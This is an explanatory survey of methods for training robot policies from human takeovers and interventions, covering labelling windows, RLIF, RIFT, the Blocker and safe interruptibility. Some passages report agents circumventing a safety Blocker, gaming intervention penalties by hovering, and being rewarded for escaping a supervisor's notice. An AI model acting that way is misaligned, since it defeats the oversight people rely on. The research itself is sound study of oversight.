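When storage is limited, Sirius first discards the runs with the fewest interventions. This worked as well as keeping every run, or better, and training converged twice as fast. But those runs hold most of the evidence about what the supervisor permits, so discarding them could make an estimate of the forbidden region's edge less accurate. An engineer who wants that estimate should store them elsewhere, even if they aren't needed to train the policy.

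### Takeovers in large robot policies

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. Researchers often use takeovers to improve these models after initial training, and in 2025 and 2026 they labelled the resulting data in several ways.

In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) label the ten agent steps before a takeover undesirable and all other steps desirable. Training rewards the new policy for making desirable actions more likely, and undesirable ones less likely, than a frozen copy of the old policy does. It also penalizes the new policy for drifting too far from the old one overall. Training pushes hardest against an undesirable step when the policy would still take nearly the same action.

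On four simulated tasks, the method raised the average success rate from 40.5 to 48 per cent. Neither copying all the data (39 per cent) nor weighting it as Sirius does (39.5 per cent) improved on the starting policy. These two copying methods used no negative labels, but they also lacked a penalty for drifting from the old policy, and Xia and colleagues blame the missing penalty for the poor results. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the negative labels helped. A cleaner test would keep the penalty and remove only those labels. On a real robot, the method succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 15 for another method that learned from failures.

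*OopsieRecover* (2026) also treats a fixed number of steps before the takeover as evidence of the failing behaviour, but it adds the supervisor's description of the correction and its category. Grouping takeovers by category could help with learning a limit, since "too near the stairs" would be separated from "too slow".

Other groups have decided against using these steps as negatives. *HELP* (2026) divides the robot's own driving into stretches that make progress, recover, idle or lead to failure, and drops the last two kinds from training. It did not find a reliable enough way to train its model against the failing actions. *Echo* (2026) also avoids copying anything from the segment before a takeover. It explains that the label shows that the segment contains a failure but not where the failure began. Only the segment's final situation is known to be a failure. In the corridor record,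 that is step 15, and the other fourteen steps remain uncertain.

*ValueFormer* (2026) handles this uncertainty by leaving some steps unlabelled. It trains a model to recognise bad situations and starts the bad label 1.5 seconds before the takeover, because operators react late. The period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover gets no good-or-bad label. With half-second steps, steps 1 to 5 count as acceptable, steps 6 to 12 have no label, and the bad label starts at step 13. The engineer loses seven steps of data but doesn't have to guess whether they were good or bad.

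A learned model that evaluates actions can replace the window. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trains a value function, a network that estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. An action's advantage is how much better or worse the outlook became than the value function predicted. During training, actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold carry the text "Advantage: positive", and the rest carry "Advantage: negative". The policy learns from both and is then run with the positive text. The labels on the agent's steps do not depend on their distance from a takeover. *ALOE* (2026) similarly stores the agent's and the human's steps together and trains a critic to evaluate individual actions.

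Amin and colleagues label every human correction as positive, which they call reasonable if experts always correct well. But they warn that even experts cannot guarantee consistent interventions. In *Q-OIL*, human actions during takeovers delayed the task more than actions in ordinary demonstrations. Amin and colleagues' policy roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding varied laundry. Since the policy learned from unassisted runs as well as corrections, this result doesn't show how much the labelling of takeovers contributed.

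*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trains a driving model with written descriptions for the second before a takeover, which in the corridor record would cover steps 14 and 15. It provides no action labels there, because nobody knows what the expert would have done. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) keeps generating the policy's plans while the human is driving, without carrying them out. If the robot would have gone straight on at step 16 and the supervisor reversed, the method trains the policy to favour reversing over going straight on in that situation. Steps 1 to 15 supply no negative examples, which makes sense if the supervisor took over before anything had gone wrong.

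Policies that plan several steps at once complicate labelling further. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), the human's actions overwrite the matching part of the robot's plan and leave the rest unchanged. If one plan covers steps 13 to 18, the stored version contains three steps towards the stairs and three steps away from them. Any score for the whole plan would credit both halves equally.

The table shows the main methods applied to the corridor record. Methods that need a window use the five-step one, unless they set its length in seconds.

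| Method | Agent steps 1–10 | Agent steps 11–15 | Human steps 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discard | Discard | Copy |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Copy | Copy | Copy at three times the weight |
| Sirius | Copy | Ignore | Copy at twice the weight |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Good: Q at most B | Bad: Q above B | Copy: lowest Q |
| Xia and colleagues | Make more likely | Make less likely | Make more likely |
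| *Echo* | Do not copy | Do not copy; failure certain only at the end | Copy |
| *ValueFormer* | Acceptable to step 5, then no label | No label to step 12, then bad | Reduced weight when training values |
| Amin and colleagues | Value function decides | Value function decides | Always positive |
| *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* | No negative examples | No negative examples | Prefer to the robot's own plan |

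The published windows differ in length, and a step count does not carry over from one robot to another. Liu and colleagues used 15 steps because their operator took about two seconds to react, but two seconds is only four steps for the delivery robot. An engineer who used 15 steps there would mark all of the agent's driving as pre-intervention, leaving none to learn from. Xia and colleagues' ten steps would last half a second at the rate of their real-robot demonstrations. If their operators reacted as slowly as Liu and colleagues' did, many mistakes would have happened before that window opened.

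### When the mistake lies outside the window

All the fixed-window methods assume that the last steps before a takeover are the bad ones. This can be false for the corridor record even if its length stays the same. Suppose the robot reaches the junction at step 4 and turns left towards the stairwell, when it should have turned right towards the lift. It travels down the corridor during steps 5 to 10. At step 11 its sensors detect the drop ahead, and it brakes smoothly to a halt by step 15. The supervisor then takes over and backs it out. After watching the replay, the supervisor would change the turn at step 4 but approve of the braking.

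With a five-step window, Expert Intervention Learning labels the turn good (a false permission) and the five braking steps bad (false prohibitions). The false prohibitions are dangerous because they penalize braking near the stairs relative to whatever else the robot might do there. Xia and colleagues' method would make braking less likely and the turn more likely. Even its full ten-step window starts at step 6, after the turn. Sirius copies the turn and ignores the braking, while Intervention Weighted Regression copies both.

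A window of 15 steps would include the turn, but it would also label steps 1 to 3 as forbidden, even though the robot was then driving normally along a corridor it is supposed to use.

More data may not help, because labelling errors can be systematic, and these do not average out as random ones would. If the takeover always comes about twelve steps after the junction, the turn always falls outside a five-step window, and each new takeover adds another label marking the turn as acceptable.

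Part of the problem is that a single label has to cover both the situation and the action. Two metres from the stairs may be a bad place for the robot, even though braking there is right. *ValueFormer*'s bad label is defensible for this record because its model rates situations, but the same label is wrong in Xia and colleagues' method, which trains the policy against the action. Expert Intervention Learning can represent the difference for human steps, where an action may have a cost above B and still be the lowest-cost action available, but it does not treat the robot's own braking this way.

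A value function could identify the turn without a window. Suppose it estimates that 40 steps remain before the turn and 64 after it. The turn uses one step and adds 24 to the estimate, so its advantage is −25. Each braking step takes time but hardly changes the estimate, so its advantage is only about −1. This works only because the left turn delays the parcel. If the stairwell corridor were a short cut, the turn would get a positive advantage even if the building's manager had forbidden it. The engineer would then have to count every run through that corridor as a failure, however quickly the parcel arrived. Amin and colleagues did something similar in one laundry test, where they counted a shirt folded with its collar facing down as a failure.

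The assumption about the last steps before a takeover still has some support, since Sirius did better when it ignored them. But that finding is an average, and it comes from tasks where the consequences of a gripper slip probably follow within seconds. An average is good enough for ignoring steps, since a wrong label only discards one usable example, but it is a much weaker basis for prohibiting actions, since a wrong label can teach the robot to avoid a safe one.

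An engineer can check the assumption before relying on it by having the supervisor replay a few dozen takeovers and mark the first step they would have changed in each. If nearly all the marks fall inside the proposed window, the window is probably safe to use as negative evidence for that task. If many fall at junctions ten steps earlier, the engineer should leave the run-up unlabelled and label the turns by hand. Similarly, *ValueFormer* takes only a fifth of its training frames from takeover-based labels and validates the model on labels that people made by hand.

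## Training an agent to avoid being interrupted

With a fixed window, an engineer has to guess how long before an intervention the mistake happened. Reinforcement learning avoids this guess because the engineer penalizes the agent for each intervention, and the agent learns through training which earlier actions tend to lead to one.

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number after every step, called the reward, and training looks for the policy with the highest total. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, and a reward two steps away for 0.81. The value of a situation is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on. The Q-value of an action is the total it can expect after taking that action. (Expert Intervention Learning uses Q for a cost, where low numbers are good. Here high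 numbers are good.)

Suppose the delivery robot gets −1 for the last step before a takeover and 0 for every other step. It turns left towards the stairs at step 4 and brakes from step 11, and the supervisor takes over after step 15. The penalty comes 11 steps after the left turn, so the turn has a Q-value of −0.9¹¹, or about −0.31, if a takeover always follows it. A right turn towards the lift leads to no takeover, so its Q-value is 0 and the robot learns to turn right. Steps 1 to 3 keep a value of 0, because the robot can still turn right after them. The robot is penalised while braking at step 15, but this does little harm if the supervisor would have taken over there whatever the robot did.

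The calculation works only if the training data include both turns and what followed them, so someone has to let the robot drive towards the stairs a few times.

### Blocking catastrophes in video games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn without ever taking a catastrophic action. They defined this as an action that the human overseer would not accept under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car that is learning to drive, for example, may go too slowly but may never hit a pedestrian. The overseer watched every step and blocked any catastrophic action before it took effect.

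When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person sent a safe action to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward. The computer stored each situation, the proposed action, and whether the person had blocked it. Saunders and colleagues then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and permanently replace the person. Because the person made corrections by refusing proposed actions, there were no earlier steps to label.

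They tested the scheme on three Atari games. They chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid by changing course at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Two of the authors oversaw the agent for about four and a half hours in each game, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then monitored the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Its threshold was low enough that it should miss no catastrophes, though it would also block some actions needlessly.

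| Game | Catastrophe | Outcome under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues attached it to other agents, including one they had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

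Road Runner was harder because an agent can raise its score by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than it would on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data presumably included nothing like that position, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

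They also tested the penalty without the blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate didn't seem to be falling to zero in any of the games.

In Pong, the agent kept attempting catastrophes because it forgot earlier penalties. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains few examples of the penalty, and further training can overwrite what it learned. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per episode, but it attempted none when Saunders and colleagues stopped its training and made it always take its preferred action. While training continued, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.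 A delivery robot that trains continually could similarly lose its aversion to the stairs after a few months without corrections, unless the engineer keeps replaying the old ones or leaves a separate blocker in place.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour by multiplying the time per judgement by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. After the agent learned to avoid the zone, the number of observations per catastrophe rose to about 100,000. If catastrophes had been that rare from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms in which the agent can walk off ledges, they estimate at least a year.

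Learning a limit from a well-behaved agent therefore takes a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in simulation, and calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region. They also suggest recording why an action was catastrophic, which takes longer per label but might reduce the number of labels needed.

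### Turning takeovers into penalties

A supervisor in a moving car or a busy corridor can rarely judge each action before it happens. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, therefore applies reinforcement learning to ordinary takeovers. The agent gets −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, and nobody has to write a reward for the task itself. The training data includes every step, whoever chose it, so the method needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions its own policy would not have taken.

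Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may notice danger and slam on the brakes just before a collision without showing how to drive well.

The method needs the expert to step in at informative moments. In the simulations, an expert intervened with probability β if

Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ,

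and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Q_ref is a value function that represents the expert's judgement of how things are going. It is separate from the policy by which the expert drives, so the expert can be a good judge and a bad driver. The number δ is the supervisor's threshold, measured as a loss of value. If the expert's action at the junction is worth 0.8 and the robot's is worth 0.5, an expert with a δ of 0.2 intervenes and one with a δ of 0.4 usually doesn't. Luo and colleagues set β close to 1. At 0.95, the expert lets one in 20 bad steps pass and intervenes on one in 20 acceptable ones.

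They compared the methods with experts of varying skill. The table gives the results for the weakest expert on each task, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert:

| Simulated task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
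| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

HG-DAgger copies the expert's actions, so it inherits the expert's faults. RLIF did far better, but it lost most of its advantage when the interventions came at random, which is good evidence that it learned from their timing. Hopping is a partial exception, because the policy still scored 75 with random interventions. Although that score varied widely between runs, it suggests that the policy also learned something from the starting data or from the expert's actions during interventions.

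Although these simulated experts drove badly, they were good at judging when to intervene. When Luo and colleagues made the experts' judgement worse, the learned policies got worse too. They also tested RLIF on a real robot arm with a human operator. The robot learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after six rounds of interaction, which took 20 minutes. In a second task, unfolding a cloth, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time after seven rounds. These results show that a real person can time interventions well enough, at least when the person is an expert user and the task has an obvious goal.

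In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene, what corrective action to take and when to return control, with a person as backup. If RLIF's penalties came from such an agent, they would reflect the agent's threshold for intervening instead of a person's.

Luo and colleagues also compare RLIF with DAgger mathematically. They show that a policy learned with DAgger falls short of the best possible policy by at most the expert's own shortfall plus δε/(1 − γ), where ε is the share of situations in which the learned policy departs from the expert's. The bound for RLIF replaces the expert's shortfall with the smaller of the expert's shortfall and that of the policy behind the expert's judgement, and ε also counts departures from that second policy.

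However, the advantage over DAgger depends on more than avoiding interventions, which cannot by itself make the robot better than the expert. Under the rule above, a robot that drove exactly like a poor expert would trigger only accidental interventions, because its action would never be worse than the expert's. A large δ causes a similar problem, because the robot can lose up to δ at every step without provoking an intervention. With a γ of 0.99, these losses can add up to 100δ.

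### What avoiding interventions leaves open

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, work out what an agent learns if it only tries to avoid interventions. They describe each policy by numbers d(s, a), the share of time steps in which the agent is in situation s and takes action a, with later steps discounted as before. Each policy gives one list of these numbers, which we can treat as a point in space.

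The set of achievable points is a polytope, a solid with flat faces like a cut gem, but usually with many more than three dimensions. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the robot takes action a in situation s. The policy's intervention rate is then

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a),

summed over all pairs. The rate is linear in d, so its lowest value occurs on a face of the polytope, which may be a single corner, an edge or a whole side. Pronovost and colleagues call this the minimal-intervention face. An agent trained to avoid interventions ends up somewhere on it, but the interventions don't determine where.

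Suppose the delivery robot can only deliver by the stairwell, deliver by the lift, or stay parked at its charger. The achievable mixtures of these behaviours form a triangle with one corner for each. If the supervisor intervenes only near the stairs, the minimal-intervention face is the edge between the lift and the charger. That edge includes both a robot that delivers every parcel by the lift and one that never leaves its charger. If the supervisor also objects to idling, only the lift corner remains.

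Their measure of a supervisor's informativeness is the largest difference in true reward between any two points on the face:

sup ⟨d − d′, r*⟩, for d and d′ on the minimal-intervention face.

Here r* is the true reward, which the robot never sees, and the brackets give the difference in average reward between the two policies. If delivering earns an average of 1 per step and parking earns 0, the difference is 1 when the supervisor objects only to the stairs and 0 when the supervisor also objects to idling. A small difference therefore means the supervisor is informative. A supervisor who intervenes on every departure from the best policy leaves only that policy, while one who objects to a single action in a single situation rules out almost nothing.

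The analysis also excludes actions that never draw an intervention themselves but make a later one unavoidable, even if it comes long afterward. So the left turn at step 4 is ruled out if the robot can't get back out of the corridor before the supervisor acts. If it can turn round in time, it doesn't need to change its behavior to avoid an intervention.

Pronovost and colleagues demonstrate the problem in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land safely. Their supervisor, a simple program, stopped the craft if it was descending too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, so the craft never landed.

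The supervisor's rule was sensible, and the craft obeyed it. But an engineer who inferred the forbidden region from the trained policy would conclude that the whole area near the ground was forbidden, when the rule forbade only a fast descent.

RLIF does not reward landing over hovering. Its reinforcement learning algorithm gives a bonus for varied actions to encourage exploration. Pronovost and colleagues prove that when this bonus is very small, and at least one policy avoids all interventions, RLIF amounts to training on the permitted behaviours with a task reward of zero. If the bonus is too large, the trained policy may provoke more interventions than the initial policy. The trained landers also differed noticeably between runs, as expected if nothing selects among the acceptable policies.

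### Staying close to an earlier policy

Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy that already knows something about the task, usually from imitating demonstrations. It then trains a new policy to maximise

Σ γᵗ (−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D_KL[π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)]).

The first part is the intervention penalty. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities π have moved from the prior's, π₀. ω sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence, and was only 0.001 in the lander tests.

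When ω is very small, the interventions determine which behaviours are permitted, and the prior policy determines which of those RIFT prefers. Among permitted behaviours, the effective reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability under the prior. Suppose that when the agent is waiting at the charger with a parcel, the prior policy sets off with probability 0.9 and stays with probability 0.1. Setting off then earns −0.11 and staying earns −2.30. Neither action draws an intervention, but the difference in reward now favours setting off.

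Pronovost and colleagues prove that the ideal solution never has a higher intervention rate than the prior policy, and has a strictly lower one unless the prior is already on the minimal-intervention face. They can't give a similar guarantee for task success. They show that if the face has more than one point, no rule for choosing a point on it is right for every possible reward. If the prior gives all actions equal probability, RIFT reduces to RLIF.

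They confirmed that the prior matters by training one on interventions alone. This prior succeeded in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT barely changed that rate because the prior contained only information that the interventions already supplied.

The main experiments simulated the lander, a running robot called Half Cheetah and a two-legged walker. The supervisor could only stop a run, and did so when the future reward from the agent's action fell short of the best action's by more than a threshold B. For the lander, B was 5 for the least informative supervisor, 3 for the middle one and 1 for the most informative. RLIF did well with informative supervisors and worse as B rose, while RIFT improved on the prior policy across the range of B. The gap between the two methods was widest when the supervisor was uninformative and the prior policy was good. With RLIF, Half Cheetah bounced up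 and down and moved forward slowly, which was apparently enough to avoid interventions.

Pronovost and colleagues also made the lander's supervisor late or unreliable. Success here means a good landing with no supervisor present:

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 62% | 99% |
| Acts 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Acts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80 per cent of the steps it should stop | 31% | 99% |
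| Misses 99 per cent of them | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops about 80 per cent of good runs | 47% | 92% |
| Wrongly stops about 99 per cent of good runs | 59% | 61% |

Missed stops did little harm to RIFT. If the supervisor misses 80 per cent of violations, the average penalty shrinks from −1 to −0.2, but it still falls on violations. Needless stops are worse because they also cut off the rest of the run, so the agent sees fewer landings. With 99 per cent of good runs cut short, the uncertainty ranges of the two methods overlapped heavily, so RIFT had no clear advantage.

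RIFT's tolerance of delay is impressive, but the table measures how often the craft lands, not whether the agent has learned the limit. With a delay of 32 steps, the penalty falls on actions well after the one that was too risky. The prior policy can still guide the craft to the ground even if the agent is wrong about where danger begins, so an engineer who wants a written limit on descent speed could not get it from the 99 per cent success rate.

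Another set of tests used supervisors with simple rules about particular dangers. One watched only the craft's horizontal movement. RIFT usually landed under this supervisor, but when it failed it crashed, which the rule did nothing to prevent. Another objected to some of the expert's own descent speeds. RIFT then descended more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. So an agent with a prior policy can still learn new behavior, even when the supervisor is stricter than the people who gave the demonstrations.

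The supervisors in all these experiments were programs, and Pronovost and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. If a person stops the robot for being slow, as people did in *Q-OIL*, their interruptions might carry more information about the task, but less about where danger begins, than those of a program that guards only against crashes.

Anyone implementing the method with a stop button should check how the software treats the end of a run. Reinforcement learning code often assigns zero value to whatever follows the final step. Suppose the situation after a stop would have been worth 10, γ is 0.99, and the engineer set a penalty of 1 for a stop. If the code treats the stop as a true ending, the training target for the last step is −1. If it treats the stop as an interruption of a run that would have continued, the target is −1 + 9.9, or 8.9. The first version therefore raises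 the effective penalty from 1 to almost 11. Pronovost and colleagues found that this version taught the lander to avoid interventions even when they set the penalty to zero, and its success rate collapsed. They recommend the second version.

### When the agent should ignore interruptions

RLIF and RIFT assume that an interruption contains information about the task. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) instead assume that the designer has already given the agent a correct reward, and that an operator sometimes needs to interrupt the agent for reasons that should not change what it learns.

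In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, an outdoor trip then earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the owner still wants the boxes brought in. The interruptions change the experience the robot learns from, and therefore what it values.

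Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the record is likely to introduce its own bias. They instead treat the interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows a separate interruption policy, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff, as if it had chosen those actions itself. An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, its ordinary policy is as good as it would be if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

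Whether a learning algorithm has this property can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of Q-values and adjust it after each step. Each moves the Q-value of the last action towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation.
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the action the agent actually takes next.

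When an operator forces the next action, Q-learning still updates its estimates using the value of the best available action. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action, so frequent interruptions lower its estimates for the states and actions that lead to them.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. In the example behind the proof, an agent can earn 0.9 at every step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 at every step on a route where an operator may force it to take a worthless action. With a γ of 0.5, the route is worth 2 without interruptions and the safe place is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa comes to prefer the safe place, while Q-learning still prefers the route. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe Sarsa, computes the target with an action drawn from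 the agent's own policy instead of the forced one, which makes it safely interruptible.

The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so the operator's button can't work every time at first. The chance that it takes effect has to start below one and rise towards one, which is strange for an emergency stop. In one version of the schedule, it could be 90 per cent after 100 visits to a situation and 99 per cent after 10,000. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also require that the agent can always get from any situation to any other. A robot that can't climb back up a staircase doesn't meet this requirement. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that no computer could run, but they leave open whether all learning algorithms, including those that search directly for a good policy, can be modified in this way.

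Interruptions are harder to handle when several robots work together, because interrupting one changes what the others experience. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) shows that the conditions that make interruption safe for agents that learn about joint actions are not enough for agents that learn independently. If the independent learners can detect interruptions, however, removing the affected observations solves the problem. Deleting data can therefore work in some conditions, although Orseau and Armstrong warn about it in general.

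A penalty on interruption can reward an agent for escaping its supervisor's notice as well as for behaving well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's note *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presents safe interruptibility as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that do not resist correction. Orseau and Armstrong also describe two earlier proposals. Armstrong had suggested giving the agent a reward that cancels the effect of an interruption. In the warehouse, this would mean crediting the robot with the value of the trip that the rain cut short. Soares and colleagues used the same idea to make agents indifferent to a future change in their goals. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker is a more practical safeguard because it keeps refusing catastrophic actions whatever the agent has learned, though only those it recognises.

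Compensation and safe interruptibility make it harder for an engineer to teach a limit, because an agent with no reason to avoid interruptions won't learn any lesson the supervisor intended by them. The delivery robot ought to learn from being stopped because of the stairs, but penalizing it when the supervisor stops it for a fire drill would teach it to avoid a corridor it should be free to use. The engineer can penalize the first kind of stop and use an update like Q-learning's for the second, provided that the log records the reason for each stop.

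## Estimating where the forbidden region begins

A robot that has learned to avoid interruptions may keep much further from the stairs than it needs to, so an engineer who wants to write down the limit has to estimate it from the corrections. The number of corrections needed depends on how much information each one gives about the limit.

### What one correction is worth

As an invented example, suppose a supervisor interrupts 60 per cent of forbidden actions and, through nerves or error, 5 per cent of permitted ones. An interruption is then 12 times as likely if the action is forbidden as if it is permitted. This likelihood ratio multiplies the odds that the action is forbidden. If the engineer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that driving past the stairwell is forbidden, the odds are 1 to 9. One interruption raises them to 12 to 9, a probability of about 57 per cent, and a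 second raises the probability to about 94 per cent.

The same supervisor stays silent for 40 per cent of forbidden actions and 95 per cent of permitted ones, so the likelihood ratio for silence is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. One silence lowers the suspicion from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent, and three in a row lower it to below 1 per cent. Each silence is much weaker evidence than an interruption, but a log contains far more silences.

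That figure depends heavily on the supervisor's attention. If the supervisor is distracted and catches only 20 per cent of forbidden actions, the ratio for silence rises to 0.84, and it takes fourteen silences to get below 1 per cent. If nobody is watching, the ratio is 1 and silence doesn't change the estimate. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) includes both problems in its model of human feedback. Its simulated person responds at each step only with some probability, which varies widely between real people, and stops responding after a certain time.

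Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each silence was a separate chance to object. A robot that takes ten seconds to pass the stairwell, choosing two actions a second, produces 20 uninterrupted steps, but the supervisor may have made only one decision, so it is safer to count them as one silence. Silences on repeated passes can also share a cause. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the supervisor's camera doesn't cover the stairwell. Three silent passes then leave the suspicion at about 2 per cent, and it never falls below 1 per cent however many more follow.

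The engineer can estimate the two interruption rates by having a second person review a random sample of recorded actions, both interrupted and uninterrupted. (The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar calculation for the replies that children hear from adults.)

### Finding an edge on a line

Suppose next that the labels are always correct and the only unknown is where the forbidden region begins, somewhere in the last four metres before the top step. The engineer has labels for n trials at random positions along that stretch. The edge must lie between the permitted trial nearest the step and the forbidden trial farthest from it, and the gap between these two trials is called the bracket.

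The bracket's average width can be calculated by treating the stretch as having length 1. One random trial misses a given piece of length x with probability 1 − x, so all n trials miss it with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. This is the chance that the nearest trial on one side of the edge is more than x away. Integrating it over x gives an average distance of 1/(n + 1). The bracket has two sides, so its average width is about 2/(n + 1), or less if the edge is near one end. With 19 trials, the average is a tenth of the stretch, or 40 centimetres.

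An engineer who can choose the positions needs far fewer trials. The first trial goes in the middle of the bracket, and each later one goes in the middle of the half that must contain the edge, so every trial halves the bracket. Five chosen trials narrow it to 12.5 centimetres, which would take 63 random ones. Ten narrow it to 4 millimetres, which would take 2,047 random ones.

However, halving sends the robot into the forbidden region about half the time, so near a staircase the trials would have to be simulated or replaced by questions to the supervisor about positions on a plan. Also, if the supervisor wrongly approves the first position, every later trial is in the wrong half. With the invented rates above and even odds at the start, a position has a 92 per cent chance of being forbidden after one interruption and a 30 per cent chance after one silence, so the robot would have to visit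 most positions several times.

Recent methods use chosen trials to estimate harder limits. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) requests new demonstrations where its estimate of the limit is most uncertain. In simulation and on real robots, it recovered limits more accurately than methods that ignore uncertainty, and from substantially fewer demonstrations. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) collects possible limits from a user's comments, then tests and refines the regions they would permit. It assumes that the true limits are in a finite list of candidates, but compiling that list is a large part of the work when nobody knows what the limit depends on.

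### Why corrections dry up

Ordinary corrections happen wherever a delivery robot's work takes it, so its positions are neither spread evenly over the corridor nor chosen to narrow the bracket. Its positions also change as it learns. If it is stopped 1.2 metres from the step and then learns to stay at least three metres away, the edge could be anywhere between those distances, and further deliveries won't narrow the range.

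The slowdown can be severe even if the robot still strays occasionally. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it at first enters the last three metres on one run in ten, that the supervisor corrects it every time, and that each correction halves the chance of another visit. The first correction takes 10 runs on average, the second another 20 and the third another 40. At 50 runs a day, the first five corrections take about six days and the next five take more than six months.

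Some methods accept this to save the supervisor's time. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) consults a person only when the agent does something novel. In many of its test environments, the agent did almost as well as one given the true safety cost. But the agent's behaviour can stop being novel long before anyone knows where the forbidden region begins, so an engineer who wants to find the boundary has to keep asking, or start some simulated runs close to the stairs.

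The supervisor can also make each correction more informative. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) compares an agent that learns only the outcome of a sequence of actions with one that learns where its first mistake was. In a task with ten steps and four options at each, the first agent may have to try all of the roughly one million possible sequences, while the second needs at most 40 attempts because it can work out one step at a time.

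A stop also gives information only about what the robot met on that run. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models a person's preferences as a weighted sum of features, which for the delivery robot might include nearness to stairs and wetness of the floor. It proves that a stop can constrain only the weights of features that appear along the same route. A stop on a route with no wet floors therefore doesn't constrain the weight on wetness. A supervisor's choice between two whole routes, one of which crosses a wet floor, can help to determine that weight.

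### Counting the uninterrupted runs

An engineer who looks only at the stops can get the shape of the limit badly wrong. Suppose the robot makes 100 runs towards the stairwell, and most of them turn off through doorways along the way. The numbers are again invented:

| Distance from top step | Runs that entered | Runs interrupted there | Interruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 m | 100 | 2 | 2% |
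| 1–2 m | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 0–1 m | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The last metre has the fewest interruptions but the highest rate, because hardly any runs got that far.

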